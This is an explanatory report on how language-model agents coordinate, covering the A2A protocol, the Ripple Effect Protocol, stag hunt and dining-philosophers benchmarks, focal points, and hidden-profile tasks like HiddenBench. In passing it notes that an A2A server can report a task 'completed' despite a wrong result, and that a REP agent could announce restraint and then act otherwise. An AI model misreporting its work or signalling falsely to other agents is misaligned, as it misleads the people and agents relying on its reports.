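In A2A, the server itself reports that a task is `completed`, and the protocol does not check the artifact against the request. If a client asks for a route without toll roads and the server returns one with a toll road, the task still counts as complete. A server that accepts a task also commits to no deadline, and it may keep working after the client asks to cancel.

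A2A enforces rules only about the exchange itself, such as the ban on sending messages to a finished task. Across the four layers, it covers much of delivery, defines a format for the outside of a message, and specifies a little about the order of exchange, but it does not enforce what the agents agree to.

### The case for a narrow standard

A2A's defenders can reply that a standard should work this way. Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, called A2A the "syntactic layer" of agent communication in the Linux Foundation's April 2026 announcement, and said that "richer semantics and interaction models" were still to be built. On this view, A2A should reliably carry messages between agents, and other standards on top of it should deal with meaning, negotiation and trust.

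FIPA's experience partly supports this argument, since developers mostly adopted its format and ignored its theory of meaning. Different fields also need different rules, as Singh concluded in 2013. For example, a hospital's agents and a travel company's agents have little reason to share a definition of a completed task. Competitors can also adopt the same standard more easily when it requires them to agree on less.

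A2A also supports adding such layers through *extensions*. An extension is a set of extra fields or rules with a unique identifier, and an agent lists the extensions it supports on its card. One example in the specification adds latitude and longitude to a request for nearby restaurants, to specify where "near me" is. An agent can mark an extension as required and reject clients that don't support it.

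Companies will build on A2A when they have enough reason to, as they have for payments. Shopping agents and merchants' agents discuss products and prices over A2A, and the Agent Payments Protocol adds a way to authorize the payment. More than 60 organizations supported the payments protocol by April 2026.

However, an extension only helps if both agents support it. If every industry or large company writes its own, these extensions could become a new set of incompatible dialects. Until suitable extensions exist, developers have to settle the remaining questions through prompts or private agreements, so they still do some of the custom work that A2A was meant to remove.

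The defense also fits poorly with some of A2A's publicity. The announcement that quotes Muscariello claims that coordination is the bottleneck for systems of agents and that A2A removes that bottleneck through a "common semantic model". A2A defines what a task and its states are, but that is much less than a shared understanding of the work, and Muscariello's description is more accurate.

### The Ripple Effect Protocol

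Muscariello also worked with Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) on *Ripple Effect Protocol*, a proposal to fill part of this gap. They argue that A2A and similar standards let agents communicate but "stop short of coordination", giving the example of two agents that keep handing a task back to each other, each waiting for the other to confirm.

Under their protocol, REP, an agent shares its decision and a *sensitivity*, a statement of how the decision would change if conditions changed. In one of their examples, a company in a supply chain orders 120 units and adds that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, and 5 fewer if its supplier's capacity improved. The supplier can then anticipate how the next order will respond to the market, which it couldn't do from the number 120 alone.

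Each agent also keeps a few *coordination variables*, such as a target for how much stock to hold. In every round it reads its neighbors' messages, makes its own decision, and updates the variables:

θᵢ(next round) = θᵢ(this round) + A(sensitivities of *i*'s neighbors)

Here θᵢ stands for agent *i*'s variables, and A is the rule for combining the sensitivities. This rule can be a numerical formula, such as a weighted average, or a language model that reads the neighbors' statements and proposes an adjustment.

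If the group needs a single answer, REP takes the median of the agents' values, so one extreme agent can't shift the result very far. If five agents favor ticket prices of $8, $10, $11, $12 and $40, the median is $11, while the average would be $16.20. Every agent then adopts the median, which gives the group a convention.

Chopra, Sharma and colleagues tested REP in three simulations. Their baseline agents shared decisions and free-form reasons for them, but no sensitivities.

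- In the Beer Game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each see only their own stock and their neighbor's orders. When customer demand doubles, small overreactions grow as they pass up the chain. REP cut the total cost from $7,300 to $4,251, and orders settled within 3 or 4 rounds instead of more than 10.
- In Fishbanks, 12 fishing companies share the same waters and each profits from catching more. REP improved a sustainability score by 25% and kept it above the critical level for two seasons longer, but it delayed the collapse of the fish stock and did not prevent it.
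- In the third simulation, 20 agents had to agree on a time and price for a movie. With REP, 70–75% of them agreed, even when most agents could not talk to each other directly. The baseline never got above 35%.

These are large gains, but the baseline the researchers label "A2A" is a style of message, not the A2A standard. Both groups used the same transport software. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of message content, and agents could send either kind over A2A.

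It also changes several things at once, because the REP agents have sensitivities, shared variables and a rule for updating them. When a language model combines the sensitivities, the agents also get extra computation. That computation is probably not the main cause of the gain in the Beer Game, since the version with a numerical rule still reduced the cost to $4,680. It is harder to tell whether the sensitivities or the shared variables account for most of the gain.

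Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. The paper's summary reports improvements of 41–100% across the three simulations, but the gains in Fishbanks were 16–29%. In a separate test of group size, baseline groups of up to 20 agents did reach agreement, in 7 to 10 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and each setup had only three to five trials. Stronger models might infer more from free-form reasons and need the added structure less.

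REP deals mainly with conflicting plans. Someone still has to define the coordination variables for each kind of problem and make sure that every agent understands them the same way. The protocol also assumes that agents are cooperative and report their sensitivities honestly. In Fishbanks, a company can announce that it will keep its fleet small if the others do the same, then send out every boat without breaking the protocol's rules.

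## Games in which agents choose at the same moment

When agents act at the same moment, none of them can wait to see what the others do. Researchers often study this situation with small games whose rules specify exactly which combinations of moves succeed. In one such game, a stag hunt, one word from each agent was enough for almost perfect coordination. In another, about sharing forks, one round of messages made no detectable difference, but three rounds solved the problem.

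### A stag hunt with one-word messages

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four agents play a stag hunt, a standard game about whether to risk a joint effort. Each agent secretly chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare, the stag hunters get nothing and each hare hunter gets 3.

Hunting a hare always pays 3 points. Hunting the stag pays 10 with probability *P*, the chance that all three other players join in, so it pays 10*P* on average. Joining is better when *P* is above 0.3. If each of the others joins independently with probability *q*, then *P* = *q*³, and the condition becomes:

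*q*³ > 0.3, so *q* > 0.67

A player therefore has to be about 67% sure of each of the others. The threshold would be 30% with two players and 87% with ten.

The four players ran on different models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Without messages, they never hunted the stag. When each could send the group one word before choosing, cooperation rose to 96.7%. In cooperative rounds, 73% of the words were "stag". Some agents tried "together" or "cooperate", which worked less well, probably because neither word names the action.

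The words were not binding, but the players had good reason to believe them. A player who plans to hunt a hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by writing "stag".

Talk helped less in a game where players could gain by lying. Four players put tokens into a pot, the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally, and players could then pay to punish each other. Each token returned only 0.4 to the player who contributed it, so a player earned most by keeping its tokens while the others contributed. One-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens because agents that signaled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the multiplier was 4, players got back the full value of each token they contributed, and messages raised contributions from 55% to 100%.

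Madmoun and Lahlou also ran the stag hunt with two pairs of models, each pair from one family. These groups cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% with them. One possible reason they cooperated this often without messages is that a player may expect the other model from its family to choose as it does. It then reaches the threshold if it is about 55% sure that each of the other two will cooperate.

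The stag hunt was a pilot study with models from 2024, so newer models might not start from 0%.

### The dining philosophers and deadlock

A *deadlock* is a state in which every member of a group is waiting for something that another member holds, so nobody can continue. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra illustrated it in the 1960s with five philosophers at a round table. There is one fork between each pair of neighbors, and a philosopher needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, each waits for a fork that a neighbor is holding.

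*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) turns the dining philosophers problem into a test for language models. On each turn, a philosopher grabs the left fork, grabs the right fork, releases its forks or waits. If two philosophers reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher gets it. A philosopher who gets both forks eats and then puts them down. An episode lasts up to 30 turns.

DPBench records a deadlock as soon as every philosopher holds exactly one fork, even though they could still put the forks down. It also counts episodes that run out of time before everyone has eaten enough. In the table below, all five philosophers run on the same model and cannot send messages.

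| Player | Deadlock when all act at once (95% interval) | Meals per turn when all act at once | Deadlock when they act one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% (11–47%) | 0.446 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% (34–74%) | 0.455 | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% (48–86%) | 0.437 | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59–88%) | 0.271 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (74–97%) | 0.146 | 0% |
| Random moves | 13.3% (5–30%) | 0.303 | 0% |

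Every model deadlocked more often than a program that moved at random, although the difference for GPT-5.2 could be chance. Copies of one model often all make the same move, which random players rarely do. Three of the models did serve more meals per turn than the random program.

Acting one at a time removes most of the difficulty, because each philosopher can see what the previous one did. Taking turns didn't help Claude Opus 4.5, which chose to wait in about 36% of its moves in the deadlocked episodes, compared with 11% for Gemini. Most of those episodes ended because time ran out. Coding agents can take turns in a similar way.

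### Changing the rules for one model

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then took Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often, and changed one thing at a time. All philosophers still acted simultaneously.

| Condition | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 30 | 90.0% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each move | 30 | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds | 20 | 0% | 0.557 |
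| Five rounds | 20 | 5.0% | 0.532 |
| Fixed ordering rule, no messages | 20 | 0% | 0.733 |
| Advice to wait sometimes, no messages | 20 | 0% | 0.275 |
| Advice to predict the neighbors' moves, no messages | 20 | 5.0% | 0.585 |
| Memory of the last three turns, no messages | 20 | 85.0% | 0.146 |
| Ten philosophers, no messages | 30 | 10.0% | 1.111 |

Agents deadlocked in 27 of 30 episodes with no messages and in 26 of 30 with one round, a difference of one episode. The three-round and five-round results also differ by one episode, so they don't show that the extra rounds did harm.

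The ordering rule was one paragraph in the prompt. Philosophers with even numbers take their right fork first, those with odd numbers take their left fork first, and anyone whose first fork is taken waits. If the philosophers are numbered 0 to 4, with each one's right-hand neighbor having the next number, philosophers 0 and 1 reach for the same fork, and so do 2 and 3. Philosophers 1 and 3 don't get those forks and wait without holding any, which leaves a second fork free for 2 and another for 4, so both can eat on the next turn.

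The rule produced the most meals of any five-philosopher condition but shared them least evenly. It scored 0.41 on a fairness scale where 1 means equal shares, compared with 0.69 for three rounds of messages. DPBench gives a disputed fork to the lower-numbered philosopher, so the same philosophers probably kept winning.

Three rounds of messages required four to five times as many model calls, while the rule required no extra calls. However, the rule requires someone to know the problem in advance and number the agents. Developers can also generate programs from a specification that rules out deadlock before anything runs.

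Larger groups are usually harder to coordinate, but a rough calculation shows how the larger group could have locked up less often here. Suppose that five philosophers have a 7.4% chance of locking up on any one turn, which gives a 90% chance of at least one lockup over 30 turns. If a lockup requires all the philosophers to make the same choice independently, doubling the group squares the chance per turn, to about 0.5%. The chance over 30 turns is then 15%, not far from the 10% that Hasan and BusiReddyGari measured.

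### Equal choices and unequal choices

One round of messages was enough in the stag hunt because success required everyone to do the same thing. If all four players write "stag", each has the assurance it needs, and everyone's best response to those messages is the same.

The philosophers have to do different things to avoid deadlock. If all five write "I'll take my left fork", each reads the same message from both neighbors and is in the same position as they are. They deadlock whether they all go ahead or all switch to the right fork. They know the plan from the messages, but not who should give way.

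Ana and Ben also need to make the same choice in some situations and different choices in others. To meet at a station, they have to choose the same entrance. To get through a narrow door, one has to go first while the other waits, and if both wait, neither gets through.

A simple case shows why repetition helps. Two agents need different roles, leader and follower. Each announces one at random. If the announcements differ, the agents keep those roles, and if they clash, both announce again. The chance of a clash is 1/2 each time, so the chance that they still clash after *r* rounds is:

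(1/2)^*r*

This is 1/2 after one round, 1/4 after two and 1/8 after three. The calculation is an illustration, not a model of DPBench, which has five agents who write free-form messages. The prompts for its message conditions contain no instruction to choose at random. Its results don't follow this curve either, since the first round had almost no effect.

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) studies a game that pays only if the players choose different actions. Identical players who receive the same information cannot reliably solve it without randomness, because nothing else distinguishes them. If they all send random strings of bits, they can do so in one round by ranking the strings and assigning actions in that order.

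The number of rounds therefore matters less than what the messages contain. Two agents who each send three random bits in one message also have a 1/8 chance of a tie. If five philosophers each sent a random number from 1 to 1,000, the chance of any tie would be about 1%, and the one with the lowest number could go first. The harness would have to draw the numbers, because copies of one model might well favor the same "random" number.

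In DPBench, the agents had to find a difference for themselves. Hasan and BusiReddyGari think that one round was too short for them to settle on different intentions, and that three rounds were enough. This is plausible, but the prompts also differed. With several rounds, a separate discussion prompt asked the agents for their plan and what they wanted their neighbors to do. With one round, the move prompt only allowed them to add a message. Some of the improvement may have come from the more explicit request to negotiate.

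### Does the protocol decide the outcome?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, rather than the model's capability, determines whether a model coordinates or deadlocks. The claim about the protocol has good support for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because chance cannot plausibly explain a fall from 27 deadlocks in 30 episodes to none in 20. The true rate after the change may still be above zero, since 20 episodes without a deadlock are compatible with a rate of up to 16%.

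The second half of that claim is too strong. Under identical rules, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of 20 episodes and Gemini in 27 of 30, and their intervals do not overlap. Most of the other differences between models could be due to chance. The best model also depends on the protocol. Gemini did much worse than Claude Opus 4.5 when all agents acted at once, but much better when they acted one at a time.

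Gemini was also the only model the researchers tested with several rounds or the ordering rule. Llama 4 Maverick's deadlock rate rose from 76.7% to 93.3% with one round of messages. The increase could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. A model that tends to wait too much, as Claude did, might respond differently to a rule that includes waiting.

A protocol also depends on the model following it. After three rounds of messages, Gemini made its announced move 76.2% of the time. That was enough here because a single philosopher giving way can prevent the deadlock. The same rate would cause more failures in a task where every agent has to act as it announced.

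A second study by the same researchers, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), kept the protocol fixed and found that deadlock rates differed widely between models. Five philosophers acted one at a time in a shuffled order, for 30 episodes of five rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30%, GPT-5.4 in 53% and the small model Qwen3-14B in 87%.

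The same study shows that agents can avoid deadlock without coordinating. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of episodes, but its philosophers never ate a meal, while Claude's ate between two and three meals per episode in total. Mistral still scored 0.827, close to Claude's 0.866, because the scoring formula gave 1 point for avoiding deadlock and no more than 0.5 for meals.

### Coordinating without messages

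People can sometimes coordinate without exchanging messages. Two people who each have to name a number from 1 to 100, and win only if their numbers match, often choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options *focal points* because they stand out even though the rules don't favor them.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that people had answered in earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. It measured the chance that two randomly chosen players would give the same answer. The models often matched or beat people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer depended more on culture. A prompt that asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans closed this gap.

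Models from the same family agreed with each other more often, as in the stag hunt. More reasoning did not improve agreement. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option in the list, which didn't help because the researchers had shuffled the lists.

Order can also produce instant agreement. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, a 2026 study of groups of agents running on the same model, had pairs of agents repeatedly try to choose the same name from a list of ten.

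*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports that groups of agents generally reach shared conventions over repeated interactions, though the outcome depends on the model. With five of the models, agents matched on all of the first twenty attempts, always by choosing the first name in the list. This quick agreement would probably disappear if each agent saw the list in a different order. With two other models, no convention formed.

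All of these tasks reward agents for making the same choice. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of task with games that reward different choices. Two copies of a model played a single round without messages, knowing that they were copies. A score of 0 meant that they did as well as players at the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, where both use the same strategy and neither gains by changing it alone. A score of 1 meant the best possible joint result, and −1 the worst.

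Most of the small open-weight models scored above 0 when they had to match, but several scored below −0.5 when they had to differ. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well at both. Their success when they had to differ is surprising, because two players with the same information and strategy cannot score above 0 in a game that rewards different choices. Something must have distinguished the copies. It may have been their labels, Player 1 and Player 2, which could work like the philosophers' numbers.

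Agents can't reliably replace such a label by predicting a partner's move. *Theory of Scene* (2026) found that when agents tried to predict an identical partner, they only reproduced their own uncertainty about which target to choose. In DPBench, advice to predict the neighbors' moves did cut deadlock to 5%, but it also suggested waiting if everyone was likely to grab a fork, which came close to giving the agents a rule.

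### When each agent has its own convention

Agents from different developers may also fail to coordinate because they follow different conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

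Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If Bob guesses from the light and has probability *q* of reading it as Alice intended, signaling earns 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) points on average, which is more than 5 only if *q* is above 0.75. Nothing in the game indicates whether "on" means cat or dog, so *q* should be about 0.5 and signaling should earn about 0 points on average.

Many models signaled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, chose "on" to mean cat, though it noted that the choice was arbitrary. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Each had a clear convention, but the two conflicted, so the pair lost 10 points.

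GPT-5.2 did worse after the researchers told it that it was playing with a copy of itself, removing the wall in about 5% of cases instead of about 75%. It then always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so the light carried no information.

Newer models did not consistently do better. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of cases, Grok 4.5 in 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 11%. More reasoning helped all three somewhat, but it made the smaller GPT-5 mini worse because it led the model to assume a nonexistent convention more often.

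The problem also affects programs that models write in advance. In the game Narrow Tunnel, two agents have to pass each other in a tunnel with room for only one in the middle. When one program written by Claude Opus 4.5 controlled both agents, they took 5 turns. When each agent was controlled by a program the model had written separately, they took 68 turns on average. Hayler and colleagues compare this to a video of two Waymo self-driving cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each yielding to the other.

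The proposed remedy is a short text of shared principles that every developer adds to its agent's prompt. It warns against any move that relies on an arbitrary convention or on roles that could just as well be reversed. With this text, all 16 pairings of four models in Cat & Dog scored exactly 5 points, though each pairing played only five games. The text doesn't mention cats, dogs or lights, so developers could agree on it before they know what task their agents will face.

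The same caution lowers scores when agents could build a convention together. In a ten-round game related to Cat & Dog, agents can learn from early rounds what a signal means. Copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points out of 100 without the shared text, but with it they took the safe option every time and scored 50.

The text also fits poorly with tasks that need unequal roles. In Brittle Bridge, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. Either can go first, so any choice of leader is arbitrary, and the text warns against arbitrary choices. With the text, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast no longer broke the bridge, but their failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each stood on the bank waiting for the other to go.

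## Groups whose members each hold part of the facts

In the stag hunt and the dining philosophers problem, every agent knew the rules and the stakes. Many teams also have to pool facts that different members hold. Language-model agents do this badly when they talk without a set structure, but well when a rule requires them to state their facts.

### The hidden profile task

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the *hidden profile* task in 1985. In this task, the facts that all group members share favor a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling what each member knows privately.

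Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are choosing between two apartments and every advantage counts equally. All three know that apartment A has low rent, a short commute and a balcony, and that B has a large kitchen. Each also knows one advantage of B that the others don't.

| | Advantages of A | Advantages of B |
|---|---|---|
| What each friend knows | 3 | 2 |
| What they know together | 3 | 4 |

If they vote at once, all three choose A. Their votes rest on the same facts about A, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Talking may not help either, since they can spend the evening on facts they all know, such as the rent. Even if Ben and Carla both mention their private facts, only Ana can see that B is ahead, because Ben and Carla each count three advantages for both options until Ana shares what she knows.

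Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a meta-analysis of human groups whose members each held part of the facts. It found that these groups discussed shared facts much more than private ones, and chose correctly less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a benchmark of 65 hidden profile tasks called HiddenBench. In one of them, four agents decide where to evacuate a village. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

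- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading to the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which the village can still reach by its driveway. No single fact rules out either route, so an agent can't tell how much its own fact matters.

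The researchers wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more, of which they kept 57. They kept a task only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only one agent's share. In the instructions, the researchers didn't tell the agents that their information differed.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, the strongest of them from 2025. Single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%, while groups with scattered facts averaged 30.1% after discussion. The best group, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%, while a single agent using the same model with all the facts reached 98.1%. Models that did well as single agents did not reliably do well in groups.

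The researchers also gave three of the tasks to 24 groups of four people. When each person had only some of the facts, discussion raised accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion therefore closed about 54% of the gap for people and 31% for GPT-4.1, though 24 groups is a small sample.

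### Changing the discussion

Li and colleagues then varied the discussion for GPT-4.1 on the same three tasks.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 rounds of discussion | 10.8% |
| 10 rounds | 20.0% |
| 15 rounds | 23.3% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| Prompt to be cooperative | 20.0% |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Prompt saying that members have different information | 36.7% |
| Prompt to share all information | 46.7% |
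| All facts given to every agent, no discussion | 73.3% |

The drop after 15 rounds could be chance, but more discussion clearly didn't solve the problem. Telling agents to share everything helped most, but they still scored far below the score with full information.

Adding one agent told to disagree raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Agents may also disagree without saying so. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) tests for this by asking each agent for a private recommendation as well as a public answer.

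Larger groups gained less from discussion. It added 35 percentage points with three agents and less than one point with seven, although the seven-agent result comes from only five tasks.

To find out whether agents were failing to share facts or failing to combine them, the researchers ran a further experiment on 18 tasks.

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
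| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two-stage procedure | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts posted in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the two-stage procedure, each agent first spends two rounds stating one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarizes the best evidence and votes. The procedure does not require anyone to know in advance which facts are missing.

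### Why the facts stay hidden

Li and colleagues conclude that agents can combine facts once they have them, but don't consider that others may know something they haven't mentioned, so they neither ask for missing facts nor volunteer their own. In the transcripts, agents running on weaker models settled on an answer early, saying things like "I agree—let's choose East Town". Agents on stronger models noticed when a fact was new to them and asked for more.

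The posted-facts condition is good evidence that sharing is the bottleneck, but weaker evidence about why agents fail to share. The standard prompt instructs agents to reply in one or two sentences and lists each agent's facts in random order, without marking which are private. An agent could therefore understand that others know different things and still mention the wrong fact.

Teams can do much worse when their messages must be short. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested teams on questions drawn from legal, financial, medical and software documents. On two sets of legal questions, increasing the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. A further increase to 256 tokens made no difference.

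### Newer models and more realistic tasks

Newer models still lose accuracy in free discussion. He, Cai and colleagues (*Recursive Collective Intelligence*, 2026) ran HiddenBench in November 2026 with four agents on Qwen3.8-27B. Agents that posted messages on a shared board scored 36.9%, and agents that debated for two rounds scored 68.8%. Agents that only forwarded their private facts scored 95.9%, about the same as a single agent with all the facts and an equal budget (94.2%).

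Forwarding facts also used fewer tokens than the board or the debate. When the agents' comments accompanied the facts, accuracy was 88.1%, and in one case an argument based on part of the evidence misled an agent that had all the facts.

Babu and colleagues let the agents converse but added a controller, a program that chooses which agent speaks next and what to ask it. The controller might ask a quiet agent for new facts, or ask a dissenting agent to explain its disagreement. Across 12 models, the best version of the controller averaged 83%, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the strongest of the 12, went from 43.1% to 100%. Removing the instruction to ask quiet agents for facts reduced performance the most, which fits Li and colleagues' diagnosis. However, the controller requires a lot of computation because it may try out every possible intervention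 before choosing one.

HiddenBench tasks are deliberately misleading, so the problem is probably smaller in ordinary work. Park and colleagues used real documents and identified the smallest set of facts that each decision required. Across eight models, splitting those facts among a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one agent. When team members had to find the facts in the documents themselves, the success rate fell by another 19.9 points.

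More contributions did not always help. In one experiment on tax questions, some agents had documents to read but none of the necessary facts. Deleting their messages before the final decision raised the success rate from 21.2% to 68.9%.

A team may also need to agree on who looks for which facts. He et al. gave four agents a collection of documents too large for any one of them to read. Agents that organized themselves often opened the same documents and scored 20.0%. The score rose to 86.1% when a prompt written by the model itself assigned documents to readers.

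Training can also improve sharing. Park and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward that depended only on the final decision. On new financial questions, the share of discussions in which everyone spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%, and the average score rose from 33.5% to 41.1%.

### Networks in which agents see only their neighbors

In HiddenBench, all agents receive each other's messages. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) studied networks in which each agent can message only its immediate neighbors. All agents send their messages at the same time and read the replies in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent gives an answer, and the network succeeds only if all the answers are compatible.

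| Task | What the agents must achieve | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Everyone picks the same value, 0 or 1 | 99% | 100% |
| Leader election | Exactly one agent says it is the leader | 89% | 96% |
| Matching | Neighbors pair up until no two unpaired agents are neighbors | 75% | 55% |
| Vertex cover | Every link has a coordinator on at least one end, and no coordinator is unnecessary | 73% | 40% |
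| Coloring | Neighbors all join different groups | 62% | 58% |

These are averages over networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Consensus was easy because all the agents had to do the same thing, which also made the stag hunt easy when they could exchange messages. Leader election requires agents to make different choices, but each agent had a unique name that could help settle who leads. The other three tasks are harder because an agent's choice has to fit its neighbors' choices, which in turn depend on the choices of their own neighbors.

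Performance generally fell as networks grew. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model the researchers tested with 100 agents, solved almost nothing at that size. The all-or-nothing scoring accounts for some of this decline. If each agent independently had a 97% chance of giving a suitable answer, a network of 16 would succeed 61% of the time and a network of 100 only 5%.

The transcripts show other causes. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, agents settled on a strategy in their own reasoning and followed it without telling their neighbors, so the group never had a shared convention. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (2026) explores giving agents parts of a known algorithm as one possible remedy.

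Agents also tended to believe their neighbors, even when a neighbor was wrong about the shape of the network or proposed a poor strategy. However, they sometimes noticed that two neighbors had chosen conflicting colors and helped them fix the conflict.

Agents can also benefit from believing each other. Park and colleagues edited transcripts and then had a model make the final decision again. Removing statements that built on another agent's earlier error raised the success rate by 1.3 to 7.6 percentage points, though the smaller gains could be due to chance. Adding correct inferences that agents had drawn by combining facts raised it by 5.7 to 17.7 points.

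### What communication can achieve in theory

In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) work out what teams could achieve with the best possible protocol. They model each agent as an idealized transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and divide an input of length *N* equally among *w* agents. They count the messages and the sequential steps; the number of sequential steps roughly determines how long the job takes.

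| Task | Example | Steps in sequence | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find the one entry that answers a query | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking | Decide whether a string of bits has an even number of 1s | Proportional to *N*/*w* + log *w*, at most | Proportional to *w* |
| Reasoning in *k* hops | Name the boss of George's friend (*k* = 2) | Proportional to *k*, at most | Proportional to *k* |

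In recall tasks, a team can search more text than one agent can hold while sending almost no messages. In state tracking, a team can also work faster than one agent. For example, four agents can check whether the string 11100100 has an even or odd number of 1s by taking two bits each. Their counts are even, odd, odd and even. Combining the first two results gives odd, as does combining the last two, and odd plus odd is even, so the whole string has an even number of 1s. This takes roughly two steps of reading and two of combining, while one agent would need eight steps.

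Extra agents don't help answer the question about George any faster in the worst case. The agent who knows that Paula is Mary's boss can't use that fact until another agent reports that Mary is George's friend.

One result concerns tasks that a team can solve with a number of messages that stays below a fixed limit, for every input length *N* and every number of agents from 1 to *N*. A single agent with the whole input can solve any such task in a number of reasoning steps that also stays below a fixed limit. A team's speed advantage can therefore keep growing with input length only if the team also sends more messages.

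In tests with Llama 3.3 70B, the protocols from the theory generally beat a majority vote on state tracking and multi-hop questions, although voting sometimes did better on the shortest multi-hop ones. The researchers programmed the protocols in advance, so the tests don't show that agents would discover them.

The theory also assumes that the query tells each agent what to look for. In the evacuation task, an agent can't tell that the river level matters until someone mentions the dam. The safest procedure in that task is for every agent to post every fact, which takes more messages as the number of facts grows.

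### A shared notebook

Facts can also get lost after an agent has found them. *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning* (Ou, Vaduguru and Fried, 2025) studies this with TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan three- to seven-day trips using a database of about four million entries. Four expert agents search for transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and a planning agent writes the itinerary.

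The planning agent worked either from the experts' conversation alone or from the conversation and a notebook into which the software copied every search result. With GPT-4o, the notebook raised the share of plans that met every constraint from 1.25% to 5.00%. Those percentages fit a test of 80 trips, which would mean the number of successful plans rose from one to four, too few to show much. The rise in the share of individual user requirements met, from 12.90% to 39.78%, is more convincing.

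The notebook also reduced invented details. Without it, 17.5% of plans named at least one place or flight that wasn't in the database. The notebook cut errors in flight numbers by more than half.

In the actual system, the experts never read the notebook, although *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes it as a log that agents read before they propose anything. The notebook helped because the planner could copy exact names and prices instead of relying on what the experts had said about them. Xue and colleagues' harness goes further by showing recorded findings to the agents doing the work.

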